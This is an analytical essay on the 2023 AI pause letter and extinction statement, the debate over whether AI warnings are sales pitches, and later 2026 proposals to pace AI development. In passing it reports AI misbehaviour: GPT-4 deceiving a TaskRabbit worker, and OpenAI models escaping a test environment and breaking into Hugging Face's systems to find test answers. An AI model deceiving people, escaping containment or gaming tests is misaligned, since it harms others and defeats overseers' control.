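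Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. For example, Google could easily afford a licence that costs ten million dollars a year, but a company with twenty employees could not. Narayanan had raised this suspicion about the pause letter. After the extinction statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The newspaper recalled that Facebook had once gained a role in discussions about regulation by asking for it. The Atlantic pointed out that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had just spent several weeks asking politicians for limited regulation. Several researchers and critics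 told the magazine that the companies' proposals looked toothless and self-serving.

The suspicion about competitors concerned only the pause letter. On 30 March, the computer scientist Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accused FLI of targeting OpenAI. GPT-4 was apparently the most powerful model, so a pause on anything stronger would stop OpenAI at once, while a company with a weaker model could continue until it caught up. He noticed that signatories worked for several such companies. The signatories Kahn named included Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI. After the letter came out, journalists reported that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT called TruthGPT.

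Spinellis understood the proposal correctly, and argued that FLI would have set a lower threshold and asked for a longer pause if it had really wanted to reduce the risk. But FLI had an innocent reason for its threshold, because it was most worried about models more capable than any that existed. It had also asked for a pause of *at least* six months.

These theories don't all fit both texts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the extinction statement. The pause letter can hardly have been OpenAI's sales pitch, because FLI wanted to stop OpenAI from training its next product. At most, FLI unintentionally gave the company free publicity, which is the criti-hype charge. The extinction statement would not have helped anyone catch up with OpenAI. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that the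 statement asked policymakers to reduce risks and did not call for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead.

### What the early signatories told two students

Most speculation about motives concerned a few famous people. That spring, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked less famous signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people and offered online forms to those who had no time for an interview. The contributors included law professors, chief executives and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

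Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, MIT was over-represented, and nobody who had refused to sign could take part. They wrote the paper for a university course, and it did not go through peer review. The interviewees also approved how the paper presented them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up what they had said. The study therefore cannot show what share of some 30,000 signatories held any given opinion, but it does show very clearly that early signatories disagreed with each other and with the letter.

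Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not, in the words of one anonymous respondent, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

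On the forms, people rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an appendix charts the answers to ten of them. They rated, for example, whether a moratorium was necessary, whether it would happen, whether the letter reflected their own thoughts, and whether the signatories were largely united. Struckman and Kupiec do not discuss these ratings in the text and base their conclusions on what people told them in words.

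If the signatories did not expect a pause, they must have had other aims. Some hoped to help the companies. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone may lose to the others. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures would make a difference on their own. Many wanted the public to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

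Most of the interviewees were worried about jobs, and many about misinformation or the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for people who moderate disturbing content, and he thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. Some signatories therefore shared concerns raised in *Stochastic Parrots*.

A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that "many" of the signatories did not expect or advocate a pause and were not mainly worried about existential risk. For a sample of this size, "many" is a safer description than "almost none".

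### What does a signature commit a person to?

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told Struckman and Kupiec that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this". He had weighed up the letter and found that on average it matched his beliefs, which is how most people decide to sign a petition.

Alessandro Perilli, the head of a small research company, signed a letter that asked OpenAI to pause its most important work, yet he told the students that he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Baeza-Yates signed although he thought the request was wrong. Their reasons were understandable, since both expected the letter to attract attention but not to succeed. Still, their signatures misled readers who took them as support for a pause. The sympathetic reader who refused to sign because FLI's safety standard might be impossible to meet was following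 a stricter and more honest rule.

Critics could therefore blame signatories for lending their reputations to a text they did not believe, but could not assume that signatories believed it. A critic who attributed a fear of "nonhuman minds" to Vardi, for example, would be wrong. Defenders of the letter likewise cannot cite the number of signatures as evidence that thousands of experts thought a pause was necessary, because some signatories did not think so.

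The extinction statement has only one sentence, so it is harder to sign while disagreeing with most of it. A signature on it is therefore better evidence of what the signatory believed, although it does not show how likely that person thought extinction was. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about being able to slow AI development. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, its wording allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. This avoided attributing views to signatories that they might not hold, but it also makes the letter weaker evidence of what those employees fear.

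### Does the sales-pitch theory fit the facts?

Executives began warning about AI long before they had chatbots to sell, which counts against the claim that they invented the danger as a sales pitch. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), which campaign groups filed in court, collects many of the warnings. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was founded that December and released ChatGPT seven years later.

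The warnings may have helped founders raise money, however. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* describes how Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke openly about the existential threat when they sought and got money from investors such as Peter Thiel more than a decade earlier. The article treats this as a successful use of fear, but the investors might have put money in despite the warning, or because the founders seemed honest. The warnings came too early to have begun as advertisements for ChatGPT.

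A commercial motive should also affect companies in a similar position in similar ways. Meta was spending heavily on AI too, and would have profited if customers thought the technology was very powerful. But Yann LeCun, who then led its AI research, signed neither text and publicly dismissed fears of extinction. Something else, perhaps a difference in what the two men believed, must explain why Altman signed the extinction-risk statement and LeCun did not.

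The executives' choice between the two texts is better evidence for the critics. They signed the extinction-risk statement, which required nothing of them, but not the pause letter, which would have delayed their products. One would expect this both from people who wanted to look responsible and from people who sincerely feared extinction but would not stop unless their competitors did, so it doesn't settle what their motives were.

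Critics disagreed about what the companies wanted from governments. According to the capture theory, warnings lead to regulation, which large companies welcome. But an editorial in Nature argued that talk of doom encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026) also thought that fear encourages the idea that regulators must stand aside. Each view may be right about some rules. But if a critic counts both support for regulation and resistance to it as signs of self-interest, nothing a company does could contradict the critic's theory.

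The companies' positions on specific rules are more informative. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for regulation and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the European Union's rules were too burdensome, though he withdrew the warning within days. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic criticised an early version but concluded that the benefits of an amended one probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

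OpenAI's opposition to the bill is hard for both sides to explain. The bill spared small developers, so OpenAI was not trying to burden its smaller competitors with rules, contrary to the simplest version of the capture theory. But its chief executive had signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and the company then fought a bill written partly for that purpose by the people behind the statement. In August 2026, Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reported a similar but broader complaint from the consumer group Public Citizen, which accused AI companies of warning about dire threats after spending years trying to block the regulations that could have reduced them.

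Academics such as Bengio and Russell made the same warning, which shows that people can fear extinction from AI without having a product to promote. They may have had other incentives, such as attention or research funding. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist whom Salon quoted, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people". But professors who debunk AI also get attention, so this motive cannot count against only one side.

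### Who would advertise a lethal product?

Defenders of the warnings often reply that no company gains by calling its product lethal. Companies usually hide such dangers. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* pointed out that the fossil fuel industry concealed the harm it did, whereas AI companies do the opposite.

The writer Brian Phillips, quoted on the blog ayjay (2026), agreed that the head of Ford does not give speeches about how much more lethal a new pickup truck will make the roads. But he thought AI companies were selling a story about power as well as a product, and that investors would pay a great deal for a share in a company that could end the world. He added that their losses would not matter if the world did end.

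His joke contains a serious argument. An investor can imagine that AI will disappoint, transform the economy or kill everyone, and would live to regret buying the shares only if it disappoints. A warning that makes AI seem more powerful shifts attention from that outcome to the other two, so it could raise the share price even though one of them is terrible. The comparison with Ford also fails because a truck can kill its buyer today, whereas the executives were mostly talking about future systems. Customers are unlikely to cancel a $20 subscription because a different model might be dangerous in ten years.

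This shows that fear could sell AI. To show that it does, critics would need evidence that customers or investors paid more after hearing the warnings, and the usual statements of the charge include none. The existing evidence points weakly the other way. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reported in June that bankers wanted the companies to tone down the fear before offering shares to the public, though a trade site's report about unnamed bankers is thin support. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times (2024) suggested that people would be more patient with AI's slow commercial progress if nobody had kept telling them it could kill them.

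Companies have also gained publicity by withholding a product. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Merchant thought such caution helped give the company its respectable image. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's greatly increased capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared this kind of message to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic named in the 1970s. But salespeople used that tactic to frighten customers away from a competitor's product. A company that withholds its own product loses sales and can only guess whether the publicity will make up for them.

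### When a motive should change your mind

If an executive's private emails showed that he signed the extinction statement only to raise his company's share price, AI would be no less dangerous, but his signature should persuade you less.

What matters is how much more likely he was to sign if the risk is serious than if it is not:

odds after the signature = odds before × P(signs if the risk is serious) / P(signs if it is not)

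Here P means "the probability that he". Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert with nothing to sell has a 60 per cent chance of signing if the risk is serious and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Her signature multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, raising your estimate to 60 per cent. The executive also has a 60 per cent chance of signing if the risk is serious, but he has a 50 per cent chance even if it is not, because he wants the publicity. His signature multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising your estimate to about 23 per cent.

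If he would have signed whether or not the danger was real, his signature is not evidence either way, and your estimate returns to 20 per cent, not to zero. His signature would be evidence against the danger only if he were *less* likely to sign when the danger was real. So a critic can't conclude that the claim is false just because the people making it profit from it.

The same reasoning applies to honest people who signed for reasons unrelated to extinction. Vardi would apparently have signed the pause letter whatever he thought about extinction, because he wanted to get AI out of the hands of the free market. His signature is therefore poor evidence about extinction, even though he had no product to sell. Anyone who distrusts Altman's warnings because he runs OpenAI has the same reason to doubt his reassurance to ABC News in 2023 that the technology is very much under human control.

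### The argument in 2026

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post received over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

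Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated fear marketing. Even people who considered the post only in commercial terms therefore disagreed about whether fear would raise or lower the share price.

Coxon insisted that the fear was not "a marketing stunt", and the evidence mostly supports him. A company that wanted to seem powerful could find easier ways than having a researcher leave and accuse it of risking everyone's life. The warning also fit a pattern, as Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023.

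In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) accepted that the risks could be real but argued that the warnings were advertising, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. He also compared Coxon's post with the 2023 pause letter and noted that hundreds of billions of dollars had been invested between the two.

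Serazio set intention aside, so he was objecting to the effects of the warnings rather than to the people who gave them. A hurricane forecast helps hardware shops sell plywood, but we do not usually call it a sales pitch. Serazio might answer that the forecaster does not own a hardware shop. Owning one would be a good reason to check the forecast, but it would bring back the question of motive. His own research also makes the effect look less certain. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies evidently prefer to show people getting things done in their advertising. Investors may want a different message than television viewers do.

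The computer scientist Cal Newport was more doubtful that the companies were sincere. In his 2026 essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he argues that if they believed their warnings, they would have to stop work at once and lobby to make the others stop. Since they carry on, he thinks they probably want to impress investors before their share offerings or attract engineers who have such fears.

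Newport leaves out people who believe the warning but keep developing AI because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win. People can sincerely believe this reasoning, even if others find it self-serving or even monstrous. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought that the companies did not want to destroy the world but would probably not pause, partly because they did not trust each other to pause.

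That month, when the heads of several companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, critics found a new way to call their caution self-interested. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reported that four subscribers had sued the companies under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. The subscribers argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. But their lead lawyer also said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through private agreements.

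On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the groups are using California's law against unfair business practices to seek a court order that would stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The groups quote the companies' own leaders at length and, after listing the disasters that the companies warn about, add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

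In the summer, Public Citizen had attacked the same industry's warnings as hypocritical. The two positions are consistent, because a hypocritical warning can still be true. But if executives exaggerated the danger to raise money, the groups prove little about how dangerous AI is by quoting them. The groups seem aware of this, since they also cite independent experts and events such as one in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform.

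The groups sometimes claim more than their quotations support. They write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. But the 25 per cent that they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was his estimate of the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean many disasters short of extinction. They also quote Anthropic's filing for its share offering, which says that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and company lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the filing is not advertising or an admission that the company expects a catastrophe.

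The lawsuit does make the warnings riskier for the companies. In 2023, an executive could sign a statement about extinction at no obvious risk, so a critic could reasonably discount the signature. Now opponents are using such statements to ask a judge to shut down the companies' most valuable work. The companies cannot easily defend themselves by saying they never meant the warnings, because the California law they are accused of breaking also forbids misleading the public.

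## Was the six-month pause a workable proposal?

In March 2023, FLI asked AI companies to stop voluntarily, immediately and for at least six months, whereas in November 2026 Public Citizen asked a judge to stop them. Many of the objections to FLI's request were practical ones that someone who fully shared its fears could also hold.

### Where would the line fall?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define "powerful", as Margaret Mitchell complained at the time. FLI answered in its FAQ that a pause could apply above some threshold of training computation. It named no figure, and it could not have used GPT-4's because OpenAI had kept that secret. The FAQ also describes the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4, but a larger model is not necessarily more powerful. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla was a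 quarter of the size of its older model Gopher and was trained with the same amount of computation, yet it did better across a wide range of tests.

The objection was fair, but FLI could have answered it by setting a threshold for training compute, as governments soon did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

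Any such number goes out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Biden's threshold would have missed these models, some of which were the most capable of their time. FLI had written only that computation was "currently" a good proxy, which was enough for a six-month pause. If the pause had gone on for years, someone would have had to keep lowering the threshold.

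### What would anyone do with the time?

FLI wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing and implementing shared safety protocols. Its FAQ cites a precedent from biology. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating a dangerous microbe. Researchers complied for about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed in February 1975 on rules under which most of the work could resume.

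The 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research is a better precedent than any in the letter's footnote, because scientists stopped voluntarily, wrote rules and started again. But the biologists knew roughly what they were afraid of and how to guard against it, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. Most of them also depended on public grants, and none was racing to sell a product to millions of people. The pause on gain-of-function research, which is in the footnote, lasted much longer. The US government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and did not finish the review procedure that allowed it to resume until December 2017.

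Dario Amodei of Anthropic later made the more basic objection that the pause would have come too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

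Amodei exaggerates a little. FLI's FAQ mentions a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker on TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. That is deception of a kind, and researchers could have studied it. But one prompted lie is not much to base a safety protocol on, and he is probably right about the technical research.

His objection is weaker against the rest of FLI's plan. Tracking computing power, training auditors and agreeing on how to check one another's promises all take a long time, however capable the current models are. In July 2026, over three years after the pause letter, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow development deliberately. Even someone who thought it too early to pause in 2023 had good reason to start building those tools.

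### Who would make the laboratories stop?

Andrew Ng had objected that only governments could enforce a moratorium. FLI partly agreed, since it had asked governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly, but it hoped for a voluntary pause first. According to its FAQ, FLI believed that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

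Whether that would work depends on what the laboratories want. Imagine two of them, and score the outcomes with invented numbers. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. A laboratory that pauses while the other races gets nothing. Everything then turns on the value of racing while the other pauses:

- If it is worth 4, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause won't hold, because each gains a point by breaking it, and only a penalty of more than a point would change that.
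- If it is worth 2, perhaps because the laboratory is afraid of what it would build, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a promise that each can check is enough.

FLI was assuming an assurance game. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the more pessimistic model, but the facts it reported fit both games. Laboratories increasingly agreed that they might need to slow down, but none thought it could do so alone.

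In either case, each laboratory must be able to see what the others are doing. FLI asked for a "verifiable" pause, but its only suggestion for verifying one was to track large pools of computing power. This was at least physically plausible, because the chips for a large training run come from very few suppliers and use a great deal of electricity. But in March 2023 nobody had the right to inspect the data centres, and arranging inspections would probably have taken longer than the pause.

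Enforcement has since proved easier than it looked, at least against American companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These measures restricted the use of finished models, not training, and officials gave little explanation of the rules. But they show that a government can stop a leading laboratory at short notice from doing something profitable.

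Other countries are harder to stop. FLI's first answer to the fear that they would catch up was that six months is too short. That answer is sound if the pause really ended after six months. Paused laboratories could have kept their researchers, data and chips and gone on improving their methods, so their lead would have shrunk by less than six months.

FLI also argued that nobody "wins" by developing AI that is unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. This argument assumes the point that critics disputed. If the next model turned out to be useful and fairly docile, whoever trained it first would win customers and perhaps a military advantage. The models that followed GPT-4 were useful, and the companies that built them made a lot of money.

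### Is AI too cheap to contain?

Kapoor and Narayanan thought the whole approach was wrong. In AI Snake Oil, they accused FLI of a "containment mindset" and of likening AI to nuclear risk or human cloning. They argued that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons or clones, that the cost was dropping fast, and that many people knew how to build the models. They pointed to a version of Meta's LLaMA model that took up only four gigabytes, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air and was in the same class as GPT-3.

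The nuclear comparison is not in the letter. FLI's footnote on technologies that society has paused lists cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics, and no nuclear example. (CAIS did mention nuclear war in its statement, but that came two months later.)

Cloning, which is in the footnote, is a poor example for an argument about cost. Companies will clone a pet dog for about $50,000, whereas Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Cloning a human would be harder, but expense is not the main obstacle. Many countries forbid it, most scientists would refuse to take part, and hardly anyone wants it done. Editing the genes of embryos is cheap too. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it in 2018 despite a broad consensus against it, and went to prison after twin girls were born. Societies can therefore restrain a cheap technology,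 though not perfectly.

Kapoor and Narayanan would have had a better argument if they had compared demand instead of cost. Several of the richest companies in the world were competing to sell AI, and millions of people already used it. No large company was losing revenue because it couldn't sell human clones, and nothing else in FLI's footnote was a product with millions of users.

FLI wanted to pause only training runs that went beyond GPT-4, so the model on the MacBook falls outside its request. Its FAQ stresses that a "very small pool of actors" could carry out such runs. People could have kept running small models on their laptops throughout the pause. LLaMA's leak even supports FLI's case. Meta had shared the model with selected researchers, but somebody leaked it in early March, and after that nobody could take it back. If finished models are so easy to copy, developers should decide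 whether a model should exist before they train it.

The falling cost of training is more relevant, because a run that only a few companies could afford in 2023 would later come within reach of many more. A limit could therefore delay powerful models but not keep them rare forever. This is a weak objection to a temporary delay but a serious one to a permanent delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that new abilities and risks would now come mainly from connecting existing models to each other and to thousands of applications, rather than from building bigger models. A pause in training would not stop this, so they preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical software.

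That approach suits most of the harms they worried about, but an incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in it. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. One was already on sale, but the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a product safety law would not obviously have applied to it.

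### "Asking for too little"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, objected from the opposite side. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that he had not signed the pause letter because it understated the problem and was "asking for too little to solve it". He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions of 2023, and he thought making such a system safe might take thirty years or more.

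He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip and cap the computation anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, which would address the problem McCandlish's figures show. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at the risk of a wider war.

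The air strikes drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky was writing about how states would enforce an international agreement, though some readers took the article for a call to violence. He was more thorough about enforcement than FLI, which wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly but did not explain what should happen if a country refused. His answer also shows, however, that enforcing a permanent ban might mean risking war. Someone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone can accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, which is still alarming, may well not.

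Yudkowsky called the pause better than no moratorium and respected the people who had signed the letter. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, signed it as a step in the right direction, although he agreed with Yudkowsky that it did not go far enough.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, while other readers thought it asked for much more than it did. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the draft, complained of "a lot of misunderstanding". He said people were claiming that it would ban AI research, whereas he understood it as a pause on more powerful models so that regulation could catch up. Russell was right that the letter does not ask for a ban on research, but his own summary is a little loose. FLI did not expect regulation to catch up within six months, so his reason for the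 pause supports a longer one.

### What happened instead

No laboratory paused. On 10 May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it intended as a rival to GPT-4, and it released the first version in December. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI had not yet begun to train GPT-5, but Altman never presented this as a response to FLI. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that FLI had had no effect on the industry's pace.

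No laboratory tried the pause, which confirms the prediction that laboratories would not stop voluntarily. That doesn't show that a pause would have been useless or harmful.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that preventing the creation of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might fail. They gave much the same reasons as Kapoor and Narayanan: the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of developers was growing. But they also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year, an idea that returned in 2026.

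### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025, FLI published a second appeal, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

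FLI had evidently learned from the complaint that six months was too short, because the new appeal sets conditions instead of a period. It also sets the threshold at a kind of AI that does not exist yet and would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, rather than at GPT-4, a product that would soon be out of date. People who like the AI they already use can support this appeal more easily, but it is harder to carry out, because a company can count the operations in a training run before it starts but may not discover that a system is superintelligent until it has built it. The appeal also leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

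Russell told reporters that this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. However, a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met is a moratorium in the usual sense. Russell was therefore understating the proposal, whereas in 2023 he had been correcting people who exaggerated what FLI wanted.

### From a prohibition to "pacing"

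*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from laboratory employees, asks for much less than a six-month pause. thezvi reproduced the whole text, which 1,224 people had signed by the following day. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

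Of the later proposals, this one is the most direct answer to the objection that nobody could verify or enforce a pause. FLI had asked for a pause first, with the means of checking it developed in parallel, whereas the employees put the means of checking first. They also wrote that no company or country could be expected to slow down alone, so they wanted the effort to be international.

Few people at the leading laboratories had signed in 2023. In 2026, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. By one rough count, though, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff signed.

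Soares thought the employees were still "softpedaling" when they wrote that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be content to hear that better commutes were not guaranteed. Yudkowsky made the same objection. The employees could answer that a request for preparation attracted more than a thousand signatures inside the industry because it was so modest.

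Some slowing of AI development followed. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

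The evaluators are meant to solve the verification problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The other steps address competition between companies and between countries. He also answers his own question about how to use the extra time. Current models, unlike those of 2023, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks even a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

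Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Others suspected Amodei of protecting his company's lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, was not convinced that the proposed measures would prevent this. Anthropic could only let in observers by itself, and the other steps depended on agreements that might take longer than six to twelve months.

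Amodei still does not support FLI's original request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that includes a speed limit, to prevent AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself. By the time he wrote this, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

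### What should a limit measure?

A limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it, and by late 2026 the debate had returned to the question Mitchell had asked about GPT-4. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. They also proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. This second proposal is close to FLI's 2023 position that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident of the effects.

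To say where a limit lies, OpenAI suggested a measure called perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. It is another way of expressing the loss that OpenAI had predicted for GPT-4. For each piece of a test text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options, and its loss would be about 2.3. A better model might have a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.1. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

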